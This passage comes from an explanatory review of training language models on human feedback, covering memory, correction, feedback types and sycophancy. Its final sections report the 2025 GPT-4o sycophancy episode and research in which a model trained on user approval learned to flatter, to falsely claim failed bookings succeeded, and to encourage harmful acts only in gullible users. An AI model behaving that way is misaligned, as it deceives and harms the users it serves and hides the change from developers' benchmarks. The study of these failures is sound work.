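| Several messages, with a change proposed and rejected | 47.4% |

The changed tasks weren't much harder, since models solved 90.9% of them when a single message gave only the new requirement. An accepted change lowered the solve rate by about 5.5 points compared with a conversation without one. The clarifying questions alone lowered it by 4.4 points, so a longer conversation could account for most of the drop. Even so, the old requirement reappeared in 31% of the new errors after an accepted change, and the rejected proposal appeared in 60% of the new errors after a rejected change.

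Coding was an exception for some models. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 93% of coding tasks over several messages, with or without the change, although the change only renamed a function. On database queries, the same model solved 94% of tasks from one message and 43% from several.

All these users were simulated. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) instead used conversations built from real patients' questions, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. Some of that fall may reflect harder questions.

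*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can do the task but misunderstand what the user wants. Their high scores on single messages fit this view. So do the results of *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), which used self-distillation to bring small models to between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance.

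### Storing a correction for later questions

To use a stored correction, a system has to add it to the right prompt. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that does this for GPT-3. In one example, a user asks, "What word is similar to good?" and GPT-3 answers "wood", which sounds similar. The user explains that "similar to" refers to meaning, and the system saves the question with the explanation. When someone later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the system finds the saved question and adds the explanation to the prompt. If no saved question is similar enough, it adds nothing.

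GPT-3's output also included its interpretation of each question, so users could correct a misinterpretation without knowing the right answer. With simulated users, the share of word questions that GPT-3 interpreted correctly rose from 37% to 98%. Filling the prompt with as many recent corrections as would fit raised the share to only 80% and cost about three times as much.

Retrieving relevant corrections was harder for moral questions. For example, filling in a false time sheet and lying to one's parents about studying both involve lying to an authority, but the descriptions share few words. Without stored corrections, accuracy on one set of these questions was 34.4%. Accuracy was 38.5% with a standard search tool and 45.2% with one that first predicted which principle applied.

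### CIPHER and preferences inferred from edits

Many users fix an answer without explaining why. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed a framework called PRELUDE, in which software infers a written preference from such edits. Their method, CIPHER, handles each new document as follows:

1. Software converts the document into a list of numbers that represents its content, then finds the most similar earlier documents (one or five in the experiments).
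2. If it finds several, a language model merges the preferences stored with them into one description.
3. The model writes an answer with that description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the answer.
5. If the edits are very small, software stores the description it has just used. Otherwise, the model writes a new description that explains the edits, and software stores that.

In the tides example, the teacher might replace "gravitational attraction" with "pull" and shorten several sentences. CIPHER could then store "short sentences and simple words" with that worksheet and use this description when writing the next one.

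Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails. GPT-4 wrote them and also played the user, whose hidden preferences depended on the type of source document. For example, the user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. The table shows the average number of tokens that the user added, removed or replaced per summary or email, calculated from the published totals. The CIPHER row uses the best version for each task.

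| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 | 156 |
| One inferred preference for all documents | 290 | 134 |
| Similar past edits placed in the prompt | 193 | 162 |
| CIPHER | 165 | 42 |
| True preference placed in the prompt | 33 | 9 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Using one preference for everything made summaries worse than no learning, because a style that suits film reviews doesn't suit a news story. CIPHER still did much worse than using the true preference. Because GPT-4 wrote the answers in both cases, this gap comes from poor inference or retrieval of preferences. For summaries, the preference description CIPHER used was closest to the correct one only about half the time, compared with 20% by chance.

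The evidence from people is limited. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and a majority preferred CIPHER's summary to that of the method that used past edits in 73% of the pairs. In another test, three people edited summaries to match a preference they had been given. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference.

CIPHER has two weaknesses that matter for the teacher. It always retrieves the nearest stored preferences, however different the document, so the first email to the head teacher could be written in the style of a worksheet. It also never deletes entries or uses their age when retrieving them. If the teacher moves to a class of fifteen-year-olds, CIPHER will keep retrieving the old preference alongside the new one.

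### Memory features in assistants

Commercial assistants also store information without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) analysed 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory. Users had directly requested only 4.6% of them, and the system had extracted the rest from conversations. Most entries are well founded. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), an average of 84% shared wording with what the user had written. But some entries go beyond what the user said. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the person might have been choosing music for someone else.

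A correct note can still be applied to the wrong request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes between ignoring a stored preference, letting it support the answer and letting it dominate the answer. The note about ten-year-olds should be ignored in an email to the head teacher, support a list of museums for a school trip and dominate a worksheet.

Current systems don't make such distinctions reliably. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems with four language models on how users prefer an assistant to interact with them. These preferences differed between situations and changed over time, and users revealed them through their reactions. None of the systems reliably learned the preferences, kept those for different situations separate and updated what it had stored.

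### How this compares with training

| | Correction in the conversation | Stored correction | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | Next answer | Next time software retrieves it | After the next update, hours to months later |
| How to undo it | Start a new conversation | Delete the note | Restore an older version or train again |
| Whom it affects | One user, in one conversation | Usually one user | Everyone who uses the new version |
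| Extra cost per answer | Longer prompt | Longer prompt, a search and sometimes more model calls | Usually none |
| How to inspect it | Read the conversation | Read the note, if the product shows it | Test the model's behaviour |

Training is slow, taking five hours per cycle even in a fast system like Cursor's for Composer, but it doesn't make later prompts longer. CIPHER avoids retraining but needs up to three extra model calls per document. Compared with no learning, the version of CIPHER that worked best on summaries used twice as many tokens, and the one that worked best on emails used about a third more. Putting past edits directly into the prompt used five to seven times as many.

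Developers can also train a separate version of the model for each user. Gao and colleagues object that this would be expensive for millions of users, and that further training could undo the safety behaviour that developers tested before release. Storing a user's preference does not change the model's parameters, though a harmful stored preference can still lead to harmful answers.

Users can inspect and correct stored preferences more easily than parameters, because the preferences are written in ordinary language. But users can't tell from reading a preference when the software will retrieve it or how much it will affect an answer. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) describes both storage and retrieval as opaque to users. Deleting a preference may not remove its influence, since *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* found signs that earlier memories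 shape later ones.

Developers can combine correction during use with retraining. Madaan and colleagues suggest using stored corrections to prevent repeated mistakes between training runs, then using the same corrections to train the next version. Before training, developers would have to remove personal corrections, such as "This is for ten-year-olds."

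## Does richer feedback beat preference comparisons in direct tests?

A critique or correction usually contains more information than a choice between two answers, but people take longer to give it. To find out whether the extra information produces a better model for the effort, a fair test would hold four things equal:

- the model that training starts from
- the time people spend giving feedback
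- the number of examples
- the computation used in training and each time the model answers

When one kind of feedback takes longer to give, a test can't match both the number of pieces of feedback and the time spent on them. If a critique takes three times as long as a comparison, a test with 1,000 of each uses three times as much labour for critiques. A test that matches time is more useful to a developer with a fixed budget.

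Several experiments described earlier don't meet this standard. In the simulated test of six kinds of feedback, all the feedback came from programs. RLTF beat training on rewards alone with the help of critiques, but a language model wrote them, and the test included no preference comparisons. The image study RLHF-V took its corrections and comparisons from different projects.

### Three kinds of feedback on the same posts

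*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a direct test. It applied ILF, the method that turns critiques into refinements and trains on them, to summarising Reddit posts. For each of 5,000 posts, FeedME, an instruction-following version of GPT-3, wrote three summaries. An annotator chose the better of two, criticised the most important shortcoming of the third, and then wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. The same person did all three tasks for a given post, so differences between annotators can't explain differences between the methods.

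The team used each kind of feedback in a different way:

- **Ideal summaries:** they fine-tuned GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to imitate them.
- **Critiques:** FeedME wrote five refinements for each critique and picked the one that seemed to follow it best. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the chosen refinements.
- **Comparisons:** they trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model. For each new post, FeedME wrote 64 summaries and the reward model picked one (best-of-64).

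Human evaluators then ranked summaries of 698 new posts. The table shows how often they preferred each method's summary to one written by a person, with ties counted as half a win.

| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| FeedME, one summary | 22.5% | – |
| Imitating FeedME's original summaries | 27.3% | – |
| Imitating ideal summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| Imitating refinements (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
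| Best-of-64 with the reward model | Above 31.3% | 45.1% |
| ILF and best-of-64 together | – | 50.8% |

Comparisons worked better than critiques or ideal summaries. Best-of-64 beat every fine-tuned model in the first evaluation and was nine points ahead of ILF in the second. Combining critiques with comparisons worked best, and evaluators liked the resulting summaries about as much as human-written ones.

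Only figures from the same evaluation are comparable. The ILF summaries were identical in both evaluations, yet their win rate rose by 4.7 points when different people ranked them against a different set of alternatives. That change also makes ILF's lead over imitating ideal summaries doubtful. The lead was 2.4 points in the first evaluation, about one standard error, and 0.6 points in the second.

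### Where the summarisation test was unequal

The methods started from different models. Best-of-64 used FeedME, but ILF started from plain GPT-3 because OpenAI didn't allow outside developers to fine-tune FeedME.

The two methods also used very different amounts of computation. Best-of-64 generates and scores 64 summaries for every post, whereas an ILF model writes one. Scheurer and colleagues used best-of-64 instead of running full RLHF because earlier work had found the two often competitive. A policy trained with RLHF would also write only one summary per post. A developer therefore can't use the nine-point gap to judge which kind of feedback gives the better model for the same computation per answer.

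The combined method is a fairer test of what critiques add, because both it and best-of-64 choose from 64 summaries with the same reward model. It scored 5.7 points higher than best-of-64 alone. Some of that gain may come from fine-tuning, since GPT-3 fine-tuned only on FeedME's summaries scored 4.8 points higher than FeedME. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed to test best-of-64 on that fine-tuned model too.

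Other measurements suggest that critiques account for only part of ILF's benefit. In a test on 500 posts, evaluators preferred FeedME's refinements to its original summaries:

- 59.4% of the time when it had no critique and only an instruction to improve the summary
- 63.9% of the time when it had the critique
- 69.1% of the time when it had the critique and also chose the best of five attempts

Even the chosen refinements addressed the critique's main point only 57.4% of the time. Refinements written without the critique addressed it 30.8% of the time, presumably because some faults were obvious. The team did not train a policy on refinements written without critiques, so we don't know how much worse that policy would have been.

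ILF might also have done better with a different way of choosing refinements. The refinement chosen by FeedME beat a random one 56% of the time, compared with 65% for the longest refinement and 63.3% for the one chosen by the reward model trained on comparisons. Comparisons could therefore help ILF build its training data as well as pick its final answers.

In ILF's code experiment, refinements seemed to work well as training data because they changed the model less than unfamiliar programs did. The summarization results complicate that explanation. Refinements were more predictable to GPT-3 than ideal summaries, but training on refinements moved the model further from its starting point, with a KL divergence of 1.10 compared with 0.55 for ideal summaries. Scheurer and colleagues had expected refinements to move it less.

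They also tried repeated rounds, with 100 critiques in each. A model trained on three rounds of refinements was no better than one trained on 300 refinements from the first round, winning 50.9% of comparisons between them. GPT-3 retrained from scratch on all three rounds together won 55.6%. This fits the later finding that restarting the policy each round is more reliable than continuing from the latest version, though two rounds brought no gain with either approach.

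### Annotation time and agreement

Scheurer and colleagues timed the annotators on a smaller set of posts, leaving out times below 20 seconds or above seven minutes. The last column gives estimates for all 5,000 posts based on the average times.

| Task | Average time | Time for 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two summaries | 61.5 seconds | 85 hours |
| Writing a critique | 182.5 seconds | 253 hours |
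| Writing an ideal summary | 195.5 seconds | 272 hours |

The comparisons therefore won with about a third of the labour. In 85 hours, the annotators could have written only about 1,700 critiques. The combined method needed both comparisons and critiques, which took about 339 hours. ILF improved with more critiques, but with only 100 it won 19.6% of the time, less than FeedME without further training.

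Annotators often disagreed about which summary was better. In a check on ten posts, two annotators chose the same summary 70% of the time on average, and annotators agreed with the researchers 81% of the time. If independent mistakes explained all the disagreement between annotators, each would be wrong in about 18% of comparisons, and a comparison would convey about 0.31 bits.

A critique takes three times as long as a comparison, so it would need to convey about 0.92 bits to provide as much information per minute. Critiques can easily do this, since one that reliably shows which of two equally likely faults matters more conveys 1 bit. By this measure critiques should have outperformed comparisons, so the problem is probably how ILF used them. It turned each critique into one example for the model to imitate, and that example often still had the main fault. The comparisons were used to train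 a reward model, which could then score any number of new summaries.

The reward model predicted people's choices 53.4% of the time after training on 100 comparisons, 67.2% after 1,000 and 73.4% after 5,000. It scored only 68.6% when trained instead on 90,000 comparisons from an earlier summarisation project with different labellers and summaries. Cheap comparisons are poor value if they come from people with different standards or concern answers unlike the model's own.

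### What a critique of code costs

Critiques of code take much longer to write. In the ILF code experiment, Chen and colleagues paid $23 for each sample, which included a critique and a repaired program and took an average of 27 minutes. At that rate, about $51 an hour, a comparison lasting 61.5 seconds would cost $0.87, so one code sample costs as much as 26 comparisons. The 195 samples that passed the quality checks would cost about $4,500, enough for more than 5,100 comparisons.

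This calculation exaggerates the advantage of comparisons. The 61.5 seconds came from choosing between summaries of a few dozen words, and judging two programs would probably take longer. The $23 also paid for a human repair, which ILF doesn't always need. When GPT-3.5 wrote the refinements after seeing two worked examples, the final policy solved 34% of tasks in one attempt, compared with 36% when Chen and colleagues trained a refinement model on human repairs. They don't say how long the critique alone took.

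The third reason is that comparisons would have been less useful here, because the annotators worked only on tasks the model had never solved. An annotator could say which of two broken programs was closer to working, but that choice would never produce a correct program, while a critique can explain how to fix one.

### Binary, written and component-level feedback

The FITS dataset (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search) contains more than 14,000 dialogues, with several kinds of feedback collected on the same conversations. For *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers ask chatbots that could search the internet for help with tasks such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway.

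After each reply, the worker did the following:

1. They marked the reply as satisfactory or not.
2. If it wasn't, they wrote what was wrong.
3. They said whether the chatbot needed a better search query, better use of the search results, or some other improvement.
4. They supplied the missing part: a new query, a relevant passage from the results, or a better reply.

The conversation then continued from the improved version, so a single failure didn't waste the rest of the dialogue.

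The fourth step gives component-level feedback, which corrects the part of the system that failed. If a chatbot searches for the wrong thing, its reply will be poor even if it writes well. Feedback that only gave a better reply would show the chatbot what to write but not what to search for.

The team trained two chatbots with about 3 billion parameters each, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. SeeKeR searches, selects information and replies in separate steps. For written comments, they trained the chatbot to predict the comment, much as RLTF-FM later trained a model to predict critiques. For good-or-bad labels, they tried three methods. The first used a reward model to rerank possible replies, and the second trained the chatbot to imitate the top-ranked ones. The third, DIRECTOR, gives the chatbot a second output that estimates whether each possible next token belongs in a good reply. The chatbot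 combines this estimate with the token's usual probability when choosing what to write.

People then talked to the trained chatbots. The table shows the percentage of replies they marked as good.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Good-or-bad labels, reranking | 36.1 | 53.7 |
| Good-or-bad labels, imitating top-ranked replies | 36.4 | – |
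| Good-or-bad labels, DIRECTOR | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Written comments | 37.0 | 51.3 |
| Better replies | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| Component-level corrections | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Component-level corrections and labels, DIRECTOR | 47.0 | 59.1 |

Component-level corrections were the best single kind of feedback for both chatbots, and adding good-or-bad labels improved results further. SeeKeR gained more than BlenderBot 2 when component-level corrections replaced better replies as feedback, probably because each correction could train the step that had failed.

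The ranking of the other kinds of feedback depended on the chatbot. Better replies beat labels on BlenderBot 2 but lost to them on SeeKeR. Written comments gave the smallest gain on SeeKeR, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that another training method, such as the refinement approach that became ILF, might get more out of them.

FITS doesn't show whether rich feedback beats preference comparisons, because nobody chose between two replies. Its simplest feedback was a label on a single reply, like a thumbs up or down. The amounts of feedback also differed, since all 38,523 replies in the first round's training data had a label but only 6,601 had a better reply written by the worker. Xu and colleagues don't report how long each kind of feedback took, though writing a reply or searching through results for a passage must take longer than giving a label. They also warn that requests for detailed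 feedback could drive away real users, who aren't paid to answer.

For the second round, the team collected new feedback from crowdworkers on the improved chatbots. Training the best system on this data raised its score on unfamiliar tasks from 20.9 to 21.5. The score measures how many words a reply shares with a reference reply, and the team reports no human ratings for this system. The second round had 9,817 training dialogues, compared with 5,592 in the first, so the small gain may come from more data rather than newer data.

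The feedback remained useful for a much larger model. BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion parameters, was trained on component-level corrections collected from the small chatbots, along with other dialogue data. People marked 64.8% of its replies as good, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B, an untuned model of the same size given a few examples in its prompt.

### Putting scores into words

Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, compared feedback in words with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Their method, ALT, puts a description of an answer's quality at the start of the prompt and trains the model to produce that answer:

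loss = −log π(answer | description, prompt)

The model learns to write both summaries labelled "Excellent" and summaries labelled "Horrible". In use, every prompt starts with "Excellent". In each of ten rounds, the team asked the latest model for excellent summaries, labelled the results and trained on them.

In the main summarisation test, the descriptions came from software rather than people. A reward model scored the summaries, and the software sorted the scores into five labels. The reward model had learned from human preference comparisons, so the labels couldn't add any information about what people want to what those comparisons already contained. The test therefore compares two ways of using preference data.

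GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to PPO's about half the time, although ALT's were shorter. ALT used fewer training prompts than PPO (19,000 versus 116,000) but not necessarily less computation, because it generated 96 summaries per prompt in each round, or almost two million in total.

Words did help compared with meaningless tokens. Quark, an earlier method that works in nearly the same way but uses new tokens for the five levels, won only 36% of its comparisons with PPO. A model has already learned something about what "Excellent" and "Horrible" mean, but it has to learn the meaning of a new token from scratch.

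ALT's largest reported advantage over PPO is less secure. ALT scored 0.082 on a test of toxic language, 62% lower than PPO's 0.218. Both scores came from an automatic service called Perspective API, but PPO's was taken from an earlier paper. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues rescored the same Quark model with a newer version of the service, its toxicity score fell from 0.196 to 0.148, which was still higher than ALT's. PPO's score might have fallen too.

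Free-form critiques written by GPT-3.5 did not improve the model in this study. After six rounds, it won 51% of head-to-head comparisons against its starting version and 33% against PPO. GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary. It was more consistent when it had to choose from a few fixed labels, and using those labels made a dialogue model more helpful and less harmful, as judged by GPT-3.5 itself. The free-form result comes from one weak critic, so we can infer little from it about critiques from people or current models.

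### Telling a robot what to change

Language feedback most clearly beats preference comparisons in robotics. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) studies remarks such as "move farther from the stove". A person watches one movement and says how to improve it, instead of watching two and choosing the better one.

The method first learns to represent movements and remarks as lists of numbers in a shared space. If φ stands for the movement and ψ for the remark, then φ + ψ stands for an imagined movement that follows the remark. The robot never has to perform it. The Bradley-Terry model can then treat the remark as a comparison that the imagined movement wins:

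P(improved beats original) = sigmoid(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ))

The method also treats each remark as a choice among possible requests. Someone who mentions the stove could have asked the robot to speed up instead, so the method can turn that one remark into several comparisons, each ranking the chosen improvement above an alternative.

Ten people tried both methods with a robot arm that had to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan. They gave 20 pieces of each kind of feedback, and half started with each method. Every five rounds, they rated the movement the robot had learned to rank highest.

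| Measure | Language | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Found it time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Found it adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Found it convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Subjective scores averaged 23.9% higher with language. Ratings of the learned movements were also statistically significantly higher over the 20 rounds. Each piece of language feedback took 11.3% less time, including typing. This test meets more of the conditions for fairness than the summarisation study because it used the same people, robot and number of examples for both types of feedback, and language took no extra time.

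The main hidden requirement was training the shared space before anyone gave feedback, which the team did with 192 recorded movements matched with sentences describing how they differed. The task was also narrow. It had a few known features, such as speed and distance from the pan, and the robot picked its best movement from a set of 32. An open-ended request to a language model can go wrong in many more ways.

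Which kind of feedback is faster probably depends on what people have to look at. Comparing two movements means watching both, so a short remark about one can be quicker. For short summaries, which take little time to read, a critique took three times as long as a comparison.

Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, extended the method by having software choose the next movement to show, based on which one a person's comment should reveal the most about their goal. This improved subjective scores by 8.31% on average compared with showing movements at random. The 23.9% and 11.3% results in their paper come from the earlier study, so they don't confirm it independently.

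### Why comparisons are hard to beat

People can often recognise good work they couldn't produce, which gives comparisons a practical advantage regardless of how much information each one contains. In the summarisation study, best-of-64 did better than imitating people's ideal summaries, without using any of them. Its reward model scored almost 45,000 new summaries for the test posts, and nobody had to read them all.

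*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why a reward model helps even though it has no information about people's preferences beyond the comparisons it learned from. Where checking an answer is simpler than producing a good one, a reward model is easier to learn than a policy. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only among policies that do well on some fairly simple reward model, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

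Supporters of richer feedback can reply that none of this requires comparisons. Critiques can also train a reward model, as Wang and colleagues showed with their generative reward model, and the robot method turns remarks directly into comparisons. The summarisation study trained a reward model for the comparisons but not for the other feedback, so the reward model may explain its result as much as the kind of feedback does.

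They can also point out that choosing among a model's answers works only if at least one of them is good. If 5% of the answers are good, a batch of 64 has a 96% chance of containing at least one good answer. If only one in 1,000 is good, the chance is about 6%, so even a perfect judge would usually fail. Critiques are most valuable in this second case. In the ILF code experiment, for example, critiques led to working programs for tasks that the model had never solved.

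The compute best-of-64 needs is a weaker objection, because developers can train a model to write the chosen answers directly, as Meta did for Llama 2. In a small test of this in FITS, 36.4% of BlenderBot 2's replies were good after it learned to imitate the reward model's choices, compared with 36.1% when the reward model reranked its replies during use.

The table lists the studies that bear most directly on the choice, with the main reason for caution about each result.

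| Study | Who or what gave the feedback | What was compared | Result | Main inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues | People | Critiques, comparisons and ideal summaries | Comparisons beat critiques, and both together did best | Best-of-64 used far more computation per answer, and critiques took three times as long |
| Chen and colleagues, code | People | Critiques, human repairs and reference programs | Critiques did best, narrowly ahead of repairs | No preference comparisons |
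| Xu and colleagues | People | Labels, comments, better replies and component-level corrections | Component-level corrections did best, especially with labels | No preference comparisons, and unequal effort |
| Yu and colleagues | People | Corrections and comparisons of image descriptions | 200 corrections matched 2,200 comparisons | Data from different projects |
| Abadal Lloret and colleagues | A reward model or GPT-3.5 | Labels in words, free-form critiques and PPO | Labels tied with PPO on summaries, and critiques lost | Labels came from a reward model trained on comparisons |
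| Yang and colleagues | Ten people | Remarks and comparisons for a robot | Remarks got higher ratings in less time | Extra preparation for remarks |
| Hirota and colleagues | People | Remarks on selected or random movements | Selected movements got higher ratings | Tests the choice of movement, not the kind of feedback |

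## When does training on human feedback lead a model away from users' goals?

Training on sincere feedback can still work against what users need. If a user tells a chatbot that the Sun is the main cause of tides, an answer that agrees may get a thumbs up and leave the user misinformed. A paid labeller who knows little about tides may choose the same answer because it sounds confident. A teacher who keeps voting for simpler explanations may make the answers worse for a physicist.

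Collecting feedback more often doesn't solve these problems. New comparisons can correct a reward model that has misjudged what people prefer, but they don't help if people prefer the misleading answer. Composer's broken tool calls exploited a mistake in how Cursor handled failed examples, but a policy can also go wrong without such a mistake, by getting the approval its developers intended it to get.

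### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy is an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

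Adding a second feedback signal can make training favour flattery even when the main signal favours honesty. As a made-up example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' votes score them 0.2 and 0.9. The honest answer leads by 0.4 on the main signal alone, but when the votes are added, the flattering answer leads by 1.5 to 1.2.

The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so this one largely measured the kind of approval that training had rewarded. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the new version because of users'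 positive signals. It later called this decision a mistake.

The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

To catch such problems earlier, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and be willing to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good. To address the cause, it said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and change its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. Neither account gives a figure for how much sycophancy rose or how much these changes reduced it.

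### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Paid labellers can also favour answers that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues studied comparisons collected by Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes such a bias worse. Take a prompt that reveals a false belief, and divide the starting policy's answers into those that agree with it and those that don't. With β as the weight of the KL penalty, the best policy for the reward agrees more often than the starting policy if

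average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers > average of exp(r/β) over the other answers

Suppose the starting policy agrees with the user 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 points higher than every correction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers would then choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Training raises agreement from 20% to 40% if the KL penalty weight β is 0.5, and to 97% if β is 0.1. A mild preference among labellers can therefore produce a policy that almost always agrees.

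The exponential also gives great weight to rare, very high scores. Suppose all corrections score 0.5, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 1.5. Corrections score much higher on average, and training with β = 1 makes them more common. With β = 0.1, the few high-scoring agreeing answers get so much weight that training increases agreement instead. Best-of-N can also increase agreement if agreeing answers are overrepresented among the highest scores.

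A policy that rarely agrees with the false belief at the start of training is less affected. If it agreed in only one of every 10,000 answers, the 0.5-point gap would raise agreement to about 1.5% with β at 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with the user. They derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy while keeping the policy as close as possible to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. In the constant-gap example, the penalty is 0.5 points and agreement stays at 20%. A developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, since a penalty on all agreement would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

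### Do people prefer flattering answers?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. They measured how often answers endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, counting only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected it.

The main result of a study published in *Science* is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% appears to mean percentage points. On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the average difference of 48 points would put the models at about 87%. The models also endorsed 51% of actions described in 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 47% of actions in a set of statements about deception, illegality and other harms.

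The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read an answer that either supported or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat with a model that gave one of these two kinds of answer.

Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the experiment that varied the tone of the answers and in the live chats, they trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. After the live chats, those who had talked to the sycophantic model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI changed these effects on judgement.

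These results raise a problem for OpenAI's plan to favour long-term satisfaction. If people want to return to a model that flatters them, how often they return is a poor measure of whether it has helped them. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a training signal partly because hearts were linked to users coming back, but that link wouldn't protect against sycophancy.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so their results only compare approval with disapproval. They also didn't train a model on the ratings, so the experiments show an incentive for sycophancy but don't measure how much training would increase sycophancy.

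### A model that learned whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. Language models played the users and gave the feedback. In each round, Llama 3 8B Instruct talked to the users, software labelled especially good and bad conversations as thumbs up or down, and KTO updated the model.

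| Conversation | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a ticket | No mention of a failed booking | Claim success, or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | Agree with even the most extreme views |

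These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the model had started with safety training. At first, all the users rewarded them, but in a more realistic version of the therapy test, only 2% did. The background descriptions of this 2% suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and treat everyone else properly, even when the descriptions didn't say that the 2% were gullible.

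The behaviour can be so selective because selectivity earns the highest reward. Suppose approval earns 1 and disapproval −1, 2% of users approve only of harmful encouragement, and the rest approve only of proper advice. Giving everyone proper advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and encouraging everyone earns −0.96. A policy that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it approves of earns 1. Its approval rate is only two percentage points higher than that of the policy that always gives proper advice, so a developer looking at the average could easily miss the change.

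Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks were also poor at detecting the bad behaviour. Scores often barely changed even when all users had rewarded it, and when only 2% had, they were no different from the original model's.

The team tried two safeguards. First, they mixed human preference data about helpfulness and safety into each round. This made the model look safer on benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the added data made up 75% of the training data. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the model behaved badly. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking test, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

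The experiments used small models and users designed to be exploitable, so they don't show how often this would happen in a real product. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, which makes it harder to target individual annotators. Targeting becomes easier when annotators chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

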